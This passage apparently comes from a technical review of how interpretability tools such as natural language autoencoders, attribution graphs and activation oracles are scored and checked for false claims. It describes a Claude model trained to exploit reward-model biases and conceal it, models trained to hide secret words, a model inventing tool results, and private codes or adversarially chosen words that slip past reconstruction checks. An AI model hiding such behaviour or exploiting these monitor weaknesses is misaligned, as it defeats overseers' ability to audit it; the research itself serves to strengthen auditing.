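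The questions in the first experiment came from earlier evaluations of these methods and were about things such as the currency of a country named in the text. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both target and verbalizer, LIT answered 64% correctly and Patchscopes 38%. Li and colleagues also gave the same model just the text and the question, with no activation, and it again scored 64%. A Ministral model scored 68% from the text alone, compared with 61% using LIT and 27% using Patchscopes. Scores on these questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer has found anything in the activations beyond the text.

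In the next experiment, a separate model learned to recover the input text from Llama's activations. Answers based on the recovered text were at least as good as LIT's on four of the six kinds of question. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by reconstructing the text and answering from its own knowledge, even if the target model had never worked out the answer.

To separate what the two models knew, Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a country of origin and a favourite food, and trained the target model on their biographies. When the attributes matched what a person's name suggested, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a target on the shuffled versions, its accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizers' answers fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned,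 which suggests that the verbalizers were guessing from the names.

A stricter version used made-up people and attributes, so nobody could guess them from general knowledge. The table gives LIT's results, with ranges across the six attributes.

| Which model had learned the invented facts? | What a faithful verbalizer would do | LIT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | State them | 0% |
| Both | State them | 15–33% |
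| Verbalizer only | State none of them | 12–45% |

The most damaging result is in the last row, where LIT averaged 27% when the target knew nothing about these people and 24% when it did. The target's knowledge seems to have made no difference. In the last two rows, each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Even so, a verbalizer that described only the target's activations would not have produced those made-up answers for a target that had never learned them.

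These experiments don't cover NLAs, whose training rewards matching each activation. An NLA's verbalizer also starts as a copy of the target, so the two have mostly the same knowledge. This makes the verbalizer less likely to contradict the target, but also makes borrowed knowledge harder to detect.

In an auditing experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training included documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed biases of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. One such bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training had taught Haiku to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with an NLA could find the root cause of this behavior without access to the training data, but agents with sparse autoencoders could not reliably do so.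 Some of the NLA's explanations named the Oxford study, although it did not appear in the text used to train the NLA.

But the researchers had made the verbalizer from the altered Haiku itself, so it had learned about the study too. This helps an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, since the knowledge is in the model's weights either way, but it leaves someone reading a timeline unsure where an explanation came from. A mention of reward-model bias at the word "chocolate" could mean that Haiku was representing the bias at that point, or that the verbalizer made the connection when it encountered chocolate.

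### One score for the whole explanation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the measure of success compares vectors rather than claims. An explanation gets a single squared error, however many claims it makes. A false claim doesn't raise the error if the reconstructor ignores it, and can even lower the error if it moves the reconstructed vector in roughly the right direction. For example, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" may help the reconstructor by indicating that the text is about Korean court records, even if that title is wrong.

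It can also fail to reward true information, as Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, prove with a small example. For activations of length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve for a given explanation is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that the explanation could describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The average is (0, 0), so the error is 2. An explanation that correctly rules out the last two leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), whose average is still (0, 0), and the error stays at 2. The explanation has halved the possibilities and earned nothing for it. Real activations are less symmetrical, but the example shows that the reward and the amount of true information can come apart.

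Lek and colleagues also checked explanations from four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the text. For all four NLAs, more than 75% of the claims were unsupported by the text or contradicted it. However, a second judge, given only the explanation, could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

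One of their examples shows how an explanation can be both wrong and useful. In the text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then includes the names "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but a reader would correctly learn that the passage reveals someone's real name, and might guess that the surname ends in something like "-zell".

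Researchers disagree about whether further training makes explanations less accurate. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Zhang and Turner also saw accuracy fall. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat, which they regard as evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning directly encourages confabulation. The models and judges differed, so these results may not conflict. None of the researchers found that reinforcement learning made an NLA started in the usual way more truthful.

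*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates two abilities whose difference a good reconstruction score can hide: identification, which is telling which activation an explanation belongs to, and discrimination, which is telling a true explanation of an activation from a false one. A person who uses a natural language autoencoder to monitor a model needs discrimination, but the training objective never compares an explanation with a false alternative, so it doesn't directly teach the verbalizer to rule out false explanations.

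To test this, Denamganaï used a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, with the reconstructor standing in for a human reader. The reconstructor turned each candidate explanation into an activation, and the test picked the candidate whose activation was closest to the real one. It picked the original explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations from other conversations. When the alternatives were explanations that another model had edited to change a single claim, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations, which is compatible with guessing.

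In one conversation, the rival replaced "trademark" with "copyright" in the explanation's claim that the user was asking about trademark compliance. Edits like this increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle between activations, by 0.06 degrees on average, while light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Rewording therefore affected the reconstruction more than changing the meaning did, but both effects were small compared with the reconstructor's usual error of about 22 degrees.

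The reconstructor should do better on this test than a person would, because it trained alongside the verbalizer and Denamganaï let it compare its output with the real activation, which a person can't do. But the test assumes that the original explanation is true, and Lek and colleagues judged about 93% of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for the same Qwen model to be unsupported or contradicted. If the claims were often false before they were edited, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, where even an ideal reader would choose the original only about half the time. The 60.2% is therefore weaker evidence against NLAs than it first appears, although the argument about the training objective doesn't depend on it. The test also covers only claims about the conversation, not claims about the model's plans or beliefs.

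### Evidence that explanations carry real information

Several tests with known answers suggest that the explanations are good guides to what an activation contains, despite their many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five sets of prompts for which they could predict what information the activations should hold. For all three Claude models, the explanations revealed more of this information as training went on, although some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. The researchers note that a model with the full text would probably do well on all five sets, so the tests are better for comparing NLAs with each other than for showing that they provide privileged information.

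They also found strong agreement between NLA explanations and sparse autoencoder features from the same activations. This is useful because the two methods fail in different ways, and an autoencoder can't make up a sentence. But the explanations are often more specific than the features, so the agreement mostly supports the explanations' themes. For example, a feature for Korean history would support the claim that a text is about the Joseon dynasty, but not the claim that it mentions the annals.

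Secret-word tests address the text-only objection more directly. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses twelve models fine-tuned to hint at "moon", "ship" or "snow" without ever saying the word. NLAs for the original models, with no further training, stated the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizer couldn't have copied the word from the text, but it could have guessed it from the hints.

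Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping model and gave the verbalizer only the difference. The verbalizer recovered the secret word for most of the models. The subtraction should remove much of what the two models' activations share, including information about the text's wording, so it is less likely that the verbalizer guessed the word from hints.

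The most direct reply to Li and colleagues comes from Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways they worded the request, Qwen was more accurate with NLA explanations of its own activations than with the text itself. In the earlier experiments, the text alone had worked at least as well as the verbalizer.

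That is good evidence that the activations held information that Qwen could not report when asked, but it doesn't show which model drew the conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained clues that a more capable model could use. The NLA's warm start used summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have trained the verbalizer to interpret clues that Qwen had represented but not combined.

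Bazzani and Mossing also found that results on every test improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at indicating a book's period and at naming the method behind a mathematical answer. A timeline can therefore become less useful while its reconstruction score rises. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that further training may replace information useful to an auditor with information that helps reconstruction more.

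### Training for fewer false claims

Since the squared error doesn't test claims, one remedy is to add a measure that does. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for a verbalizer that tries to reconstruct the original text from an activation. The verbalizer writes eight candidates for each activation. A candidate's score depends on how well another model can use it alone to answer one question about the gist of the text and one about a detail, and on how many names and numbers match the original. Preference training then uses pairs of candidates to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Training on only the better candidates barely helped, so the contrast with worse ones seems to matter.

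The method recovered more information. With a small Qwen model as the verbalizer for Llama's activations, the overall score rose from 0.39 to 0.62, compared with 0.49 for the best competing method. Zhao and colleagues also tried it on one-sentence summaries of patient notes, where it gave an invented name for 10% of patients. Three methods trained on questions and answers, including an activation oracle, gave invented names for 87% to 99% of patients.

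Preference training didn't cause this apparently large drop in false claims, because the rate was already 6% before that stage. The low rate more likely comes from asking the verbalizer to reconstruct a text instead of asking it for the patient's name, which pushes a model to give one. The verbalizer also gave the correct name for only 3% of patients, so most of the time it gave none. For a timeline, leaving a name out is much better than making one up. Preference training also lowered accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, no better than answering without any information about the patient, and raised the share of highly repetitive outputs on the main test set from under 1% to 28%.

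Lek and colleagues change the reconstructor instead. In their Flow-NLA, it receives a noisy version of the activation along with the explanation and is trained to remove the noise. In the example with four directions, an explanation that rules out two of them now earns a reward, because it helps the reconstructor determine which direction the noisy activation came from. They also trained standard NLAs for comparison. Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% for a Gemma model and from 84% to 72% for Qwen, with similar usefulness overall. The method needs no access to the text, but most claims still failed the check.

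After 500 rounds of normal training, Bazzani and Mossing ran 50 more in which a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each explanation with the text and with several possible continuations. Specific, correct claims raised the reward and false ones lowered it. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate, and the only clear loss was that the explanations became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

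They had first tried using a judge throughout training, with much worse results. The explanations contained fewer false claims, but mainly because they had become vague and hedged. One test passage announces a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA wrongly placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with a judge throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is true but would fit thousands of other passages. The short final phase avoided most of this, probably because the verbalizer had too little time to learn to avoid errors by being vague. The vagueness score of its explanations rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

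A judge that works from the text can also push explanations towards describing the text, which the reader of a timeline already has. A strict judge would reject a claim that the model internally represented "spider" if the word appeared nowhere in the passage. Bazzani and Mossing reduce this risk by instructing the judge to ignore claims about the model's inner state, so they don't affect the reward. As a result, the training could make an explanation more reliable about whether a passage mentions Cornell but no more reliable about whether the model internally represents the situation as a possible test.

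## Fidelity scores for a whole explanation

Training reduces false claims, but many remain, so a timeline of generated explanations needs to show how good each one is. The easiest measure to add is the reconstruction error, which an NLA's reconstructor can compute for any explanation. Researchers usually convert this error to a score where 1 means perfect reconstruction, which readers could easily mistake for a measure of the explanation's accuracy.

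### Fraction of variance explained

The usual conversion is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

L is the average squared error between the activations and their reconstructions. The denominator is the average squared error of a reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always outputs the average activation, h̄. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than that average, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report values of about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 for their finished NLAs.

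The denominator of the FVE depends on the texts. For example, an NLA with an average squared error of 0.15 has an FVE of 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7 on varied web text, where the average squared distance from h̄ is 0.5. On a set of similar customer-service chats, where that distance is only 0.25, the same error gives an FVE of 0.4, even though the reconstructions are equally close.

Comparing models by FVE is also risky. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the two Haiku NLAs throughout training, but its explanations did best on four of the five tests with known answers. The models also differ in other ways, which limits this comparison.

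A published FVE describes an NLA's average performance, not the explanation on the screen. To score a single token, a designer can replace L with that token's squared error. Suppose three tokens have errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, and the denominator is 0.5. Their scores are 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2, which average 0.5. Printing 0.5 beside all three would hide that the third explanation led to a worse reconstruction than guessing the average activation. A differently worded explanation of the same activation could also have a different score.

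A score also needs a baseline, because a reconstructor can score well from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing trained one on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They were checking an experimental NLA that reads 12 neighbouring activations and reaches about 0.8. That NLA tends to copy the text, quoting an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens word for word, compared with 2.8 for their standard NLA. Much of a good FVE can therefore come from words the timeline's reader can already see.

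### An audit that flips one claim at a time

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much a reconstruction score depends on an explanation's individual claims, using the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and ordinary web text. A judge model changed the value of one specific claim in an explanation and left everything else alone. The reconstructor then processed both versions. Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" if the change lowers the score by more than a set threshold.

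The score in this audit is the cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction, after subtracting the average activation and rescaling so that mismatched pairs get 0. The explanations scored 0.84 on average, but of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% (about 32 claims) at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

For a single activation, a reconstruction with a cosine of 0.84 can have a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of at most about 0.71, the square of the cosine. A display that doesn't name its measure could therefore make the same reconstruction look noticeably better or worse.

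An invented example shows how a false date can survive. Suppose an activation has four numbers, (7, 5, 5, 1), which stand for a royal court, Korea, a formal chronicle and the year 1519. The average activation is zero, and the average squared distance from it is 7² + 5² + 5² + 1² = 100.

| Explanation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Score (FVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean court chronicle, 1519 | (4, 1, 3, 1) | 29 | 0.71 |
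| Korean court chronicle, 1619 | (4, 1, 3, 0) | 30 | 0.70 |
| Korean football chronicle, 1519 | (0, 1, 3, 1) | 69 | 0.31 |

The wrong date lowers the score by only 0.01, even though the reconstructor in this example recovers the year perfectly from the correct date, because the year makes up a small part of the activation. Cosine similarity falls only from 0.943 to 0.941, so the date would count as ungrounded in Dingeto's audit.

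The audit could miss real facts in the same way, so Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the score identified it only 28% of the time. An explanation may also state the same thing twice, so changing one mention leaves the other for the reconstructor to use.

Several other controls support the low figure. The first judge model Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made grounding look about seven times more common. The judge used for the final results, an open Gemma model, made valid edits 99.3% of the time. Flips that carried no signal mostly changed the score by less than 0.017, below the smallest threshold. The reconstructor also didn't depend on exact phrasing. Paraphrased explanations kept 89% of their score, while explanations with the content words masked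 kept only 4%.

Dingeto concludes that the score follows the gist of the text rather than its specific facts. Linear probes also recovered the gist from a single activation more often than specific facts, about 18% of the time compared with about 6%, after correction for chance. Many of the specific facts were probably not in the activation in any form the NLA could use.

In a separate check, about 75% of the NLA's claims were false to begin with, so many flips must have replaced one false claim with another, as in Denamganaï's test. The 2% therefore doesn't mean that the reconstructor ignores 98% of true facts. The audit shows that a high score gives little assurance about a specific claim, but it doesn't show whether the reconstructor overlooks true details or the verbalizer rarely supplies them.

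### Claims that matter to the score but are false

A grounded claim can also be false. Dingeto trained small models on template stories with known facts, then trained NLAs on the models' activations. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. In the explanation, she is at a market with a mirror, yet the explanation scores 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowers the score by about 0.1, while changing the correct name, "Mia", lowers it by only 0.01.

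In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed a private code, in which false words conveyed useful information to the reconstructor. When Dingeto switched to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer, the share of these coded claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Scoring explanations with an independent reconstructor is therefore a useful check, although it requires training another model.

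It is unclear whether large NLAs do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French caused only small drops in FVE, and they saw little evidence of hidden codes. Those tests would catch a code that depends on exact wording, but they could miss one in which a false fact stands for something else, because the false fact would still be there after rewording or translation.

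### Training the model under study

Dingeto's proposed remedy, RECAP, changes the model under study instead of the NLA. During training, it adds small linear predictors that read the activations at one layer. Each predictor has to recover some chosen content, such as whether a particular word appeared in the recent text. The model then minimises

language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

where w sets the weight of the second term. This pushes the model to store the chosen content where a simple probe can find it.

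In the template stories, new NLAs trained on such models gave the chosen content correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. Results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model, with 64 chosen words. The words the NLA gave were correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% for a control model. Probes did much better than the NLA's text. Given one true and one false claim, a fresh probe ranked the true one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% for the control.

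Dingeto also simulated an adversary who replaces a true word in an explanation with whichever false word best preserves the reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would incur, so the reconstruction score is a poor way to detect false words chosen to evade it. The probe still ranked true words above these false ones 95% of the time, while the control model's probe fell to chance.

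The remedy has serious limits for a timeline. Developers have to build it into training, so it can't help with an existing model. Most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. The remedy also covers only the chosen words, and on other words the probe did no better than the control. Choosing 64 words caused no clear harm, but choosing 512 made the model measurably worse at predicting text. RECAP also shows what an activation stores but not whether the model uses it, and in Dingeto's test, altering the activation barely changed the model's behaviour.

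### Tests with known answers

Researchers can test an NLA on cases where they know what its explanations should reveal, instead of scoring reconstructions. Bazzani and Mossing assembled a set of such tests for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Latent knowledge | How accurately explanations indicate a blogger's age, a book's period or a writer's native language |
| Hint influence | How well explanations separate errors caused by a misleading hint from errors the model makes anyway |
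| Fabrication | How often explanations indicate that the model has invented a fact |
| Secret word | How often a judge can find the word in three guesses |
| Mathematics | How often at least one of five explanations names a plausible method |
| Claim accuracy | The share of checkable claims about the text that are correct |
| Injected concept | How often explanations mention a concept that the researchers added to the activations |

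The hint test comes closest to the questions that auditors ask. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. They also ran the last question without the misleading mark to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then had to work this out from the explanation. Nobody could look it up in the text, because it depends on what the model would have done without the mark.

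For the fabrication test, the researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it made up a result without admitting it. On transcripts without fabrication, only about 1% of explanations suggested it. But the scores varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing don't use this test to compare NLAs.

The book-period and mathematics scores fell even as FVE rose, so a higher FVE doesn't guarantee better results on these tests. The hint scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds, possibly because activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Scores for finding secret words and injected concepts kept improving for most of the training.

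As with the any-of-50 rule, the result depends on how the researchers count. If each explanation had an independent 20% chance of naming a plausible method, at least one of five would do so 67% of the time. For a reader who sees only one explanation, the 20% is the relevant figure. The claim-accuracy score leaves out claims that nobody can check.

Scores like these belong in a description of the tool, along with the model and dataset. They can't show whether the explanation on the screen is a good one. Some also don't transfer to other models. For example, the latent-knowledge test is less informative for Claude Opus 4.8, which does well from the text alone.

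### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

Attribution graphs show which internal features influenced an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds them with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using features that people can inspect. Because the imitation is never exact, the graph includes error nodes, which represent the difference between a block's real output and the transcoder's version of it (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*).

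An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a reader who traces an influence back to one can go no further. This can hide the whole explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude an obfuscated request for malware, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the obfuscated words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. In a joint post on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes are often too prevalent for researchers to trace the important circuits.

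*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines two scores for how much of a graph the features account for. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the nodes, with more weight given to those that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is the fraction of influence from the input tokens to the output that travels only through nodes that aren't errors.

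Suppose an output depends on feature A, A depends on feature B, and B depends on an input token. At each step, 20% of the influence comes from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, because 80% of each node's input is explained. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51, because a path counts only if it avoids error nodes at every step.

In a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, transcoders that can write to several later layers scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while transcoders confined to one layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The single-layer transcoders need longer paths, which create more opportunities for error. A display that showed only completeness would make the two types of transcoder look interchangeable.

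Removing minor nodes to make a graph readable also lowers its score, because their influence then counts as error. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and the default version with 55 nodes had 0.70. The score shown should therefore be the one for the graph on the screen. When users select and group features in Neuronpedia, its scores give credit only to the grouped features, according to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025). Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score such hand-picked diagrams, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

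A high score doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph made from all of a model's own feed-forward neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. Nothing is missing from that graph, but single neurons are often hard to interpret. More active features can also raise the score. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, one method ranked second on replacement despite the worst reconstruction error, and the paper attributes that ranking to the method's 452 active features per token, compared with 360. Designers should print the number of features beside the score.

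The graphs can also omit the most interesting step without lowering their fidelity scores. The standard method takes the model's attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them. When Claude was asked which year the Second World War ended, it chose option B. The graph traced this choice to a feature for text after "(b)", but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year. Neuronpedia now supports extended graphs that include attention, which should help in such cases.

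Both scores are based on the imitation's account of the computation, and the model may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by switching features off and measuring the effects on later features. These effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the influences the graphs predicted, which is encouraging. However, when they compared how disturbances spread through the model and through the imitation, the differences grew considerably over several layers.

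### Scores for feature labels

Labels for features need a different kind of score. In a detection test, a judge model is given a label and a set of passages, and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. The score is usually the judge's accuracy, with active and inactive passages weighted equally. It measures how well the label predicts when the feature is active.

A wrong label can score highly. Ameisen and colleagues describe mistaking a feature that represents adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, such as 36 + 59, for one that represents sums ending in 5. Suppose the feature is active only when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9. The label "sum ends in 5" fits every active example, but it also fits nine of the other 99 combinations of last digits, such as 7 and 8. With additions chosen at random, the judge would be right on 100% of active examples and 91% of inactive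 ones, for a score of about 95%. A test with near misses such as 47 + 28 would expose the mistake.

Weighting active and inactive passages equally can make a label look more precise than it will be on a timeline. Suppose a label is right for 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones, but its feature is active in only 1% of ordinary passages. Out of 10,000 ordinary passages, the label would fit 90 active ones and 990 inactive ones, so only about 8% of the passages that fit the label would activate the feature.

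Even a perfect detection score wouldn't show that the model uses the feature as the label suggests. This is especially important because Heap and colleagues found that standard label scores were often similar for trained and random networks. Hanna and colleagues say that how best to evaluate feature interpretations is an open question.

Many pages show a label without a score. For example, the circuit-tracer interface displays a feature's strongest examples and the output words it promotes, and lets users write their own label. Hanna and colleagues mention no test of how well that label fits. This is fine for a researcher's working notes, but once someone shares the graph, readers can't distinguish a tested label from a first guess. A tag such as "label not tested" would let them.

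### What to call each number

A display may show a reconstruction score beside an explanation if it names the score, gives the value for that token and includes a baseline. A reasonable caption would be: "Reconstruction score for this token (FVE): 0.70. Last 12 tokens of text alone: 0.64. This score does not measure whether individual claims are true." The baseline must come from the same model, layer and dataset as the score.

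A score of 0.70 doesn't mean that an explanation is 70% true or "70% faithful", because the measure can rank mostly false explanations far above the original text. When Dingeto gave the Qwen reconstructor the original text in place of an explanation, the score was only 0.27, even though no information about the text was missing. The NLA's own explanations scored 0.84, although about three quarters of their claims were false. The reconstructor had learned from explanations and not from ordinary text, which accounts for part of the gap.

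The other scores need similar care:

| Score | Accurate wording | False wording |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of 0.70 over a dataset | "Average reconstruction on web text: 0.70" | "This explanation captures 70% of the model's thoughts" |
| Claim accuracy of 40% | "In tests, 40% of this tool's checkable claims were correct" | "This explanation is 40% correct" |
| Completeness of 0.80 | "On average, 80% of the influence on each node comes from nodes other than errors" | "This graph explains 80% of the answer" |
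| Detection score of 90% | "A judge using this label sorted 90% of test passages correctly" | "The model is 90% likely to be thinking about this" |

Labelling the score "70% confidence" would also be false, because it implies that about 70% of such explanations are correct, and nobody has matched reconstruction scores to rates of correct explanations. Until someone does, the score is most defensible as a warning. A value far below the tool's usual range suggests that the explanation left out much of the information needed for reconstruction, or that its wording was unusual. A display could mark those tokens "poor reconstruction" and leave the rest without a badge, since a green tick for a high score would imply that somebody had checked the claims.

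## Checking a single claim

A tick beside one claim is easier to justify than a tick beside a whole explanation, provided readers can find out which check it stands for. Checks range from looking the claim up in the text, which takes the least work, to changing something inside the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies, which takes the most.

An explanation must be split into claims before it can be checked, and researchers usually use a language model for this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was generally reliable but sometimes put claims in the wrong category. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 also sorted the claims into those about the text so far, those about what would come next, and those that could not be checked. A panel needs the same sorting because no single check works for every claim.

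### Comparison with the source text

Lek and colleagues had a judge model decide whether the text before the activation supported each claim, contradicted it or did neither. The judge had to quote the exact evidence for any support or contradiction it found. A timeline should keep that quotation, because readers can check it in seconds without trusting the judge. It should also distinguish false claims from unsupported ones, which could still be true. In the text about Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, the claim that his name is Kristopher Ellis is false, while a claim that he lives in Texas would only be unsupported.

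Claims about what comes next can be checked against sampled continuations. During training, Bazzani and Mossing's judge received four, each up to 40 tokens long. One match suggests that the expectation was reasonable, but four misses are only weak evidence against it. A continuation that the model would write 30% of the time has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of not appearing in any of the four samples.

NLAs are right about themes more often than about names and details, so how specific a claim is gives a rough idea of its reliability before anyone checks it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that most false claims were at least related to the text, and they recommend reading explanations for themes. A designer could follow this advice by showing names, numbers and quotations in grey until somebody has checked them.

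However, a claim can be so general that it is true of almost any text. Bazzani and Mossing told their judge to give almost no credit for statements like "this is a text about a topic". Without a similar rule, a panel could fill up with ticks beside claims that are useless to readers.

Readers can't tell from the text whether a claim is right about the activation, since the verbalizer may have guessed a true detail, and a false one may reflect a real association. Denamganaï argues more generally that giving a monitor the activations as well as the transcript can improve its performance only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. Comparing claims with the text therefore works best where readers least need a timeline. It is still worth doing, because it catches inventions such as the white jacket before anyone relies on them.

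### Recurrence at nearby tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often claims from the final token appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, and the researchers give more weight to a specific claim when it appears at several tokens. This check also works for claims about the model's internal state, but the researchers could measure its accuracy only for claims about the text.

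Recurrence can raise the odds that a claim is true without making it probable. Suppose 25% of claims are true, and that 60% of true claims recur but only 20% of false ones do. Out of 100 claims, 15 true ones and 15 false ones recur, so a recurring claim has a 50% chance of being true. That is twice as good as before, but still only even odds. (These rates are invented.)

The check fails when the verbalizer tends to make the same claim whatever the input. After Zhang and Turner's tampered warm start, the verbalizer reliably wrote that Carthage must be destroyed, and that claim would have recurred at nearly every token. The ten explanations also aren't independent, because they come from one verbalizer and neighbouring activations carry much of the same information. A useful control is to run the verbalizer on unrelated texts and count how often the claim appears. If "the user is a non-native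 speaker" appears in a third of all explanations, its recurrence in one transcript is weak evidence for it.

True claims can also fail this check, because some information is concentrated in a few activations. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations mentioned a secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. But when the model had invented a result, explanations from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention. Requiring a claim to recur would work fairly well for inventions but would discard many correct mentions of secret words.

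### Agreement across repeated samples

A verbalizer samples its words, so running it twenty times on the same activation shows which answers are stable. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If 15 of 20 answers are "blue", agreement is 75%.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether this share works as a confidence score. They used a secret-word task from *Activation Oracles* (2025), in which each copy of a target model has learned to hint at one of 20 words without ever writing it. They sent the target a message such as "Hint me", then gave an oracle the activations from its last ten tokens and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The 20 words, 100 messages and three questions gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. They tested four oracles, for Qwen and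 Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The oracles never received the target's text, and without the activations they could have been right at most one time in 20.

The researchers compared five ways to get a confidence score. The table gives the range across the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
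| The probability of the label "very high" when the oracle must choose one of five labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| The probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement over 20 samples (temperature 1.0) | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scores for the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

To get the calibration error, the researchers put the answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

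calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − confidence in bin|

Separation is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence is useless for telling them apart. A display needs both separation and calibration error, because an oracle that is right 22% of the time and always reports 22% would have a calibration error of zero, but its readers couldn't tell which answers to believe.

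Prompting the oracle for a confidence number gave no useful signal. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B output "100" almost every time but was right only 21.7% of the time, for a calibration error of 1 − 0.217 = 0.783 and a separation of 0.5. On Qwen3.6-27B, the numbers averaged higher for wrong answers than for right ones. In one pair of samples from a model that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer, but agreement over 20 samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

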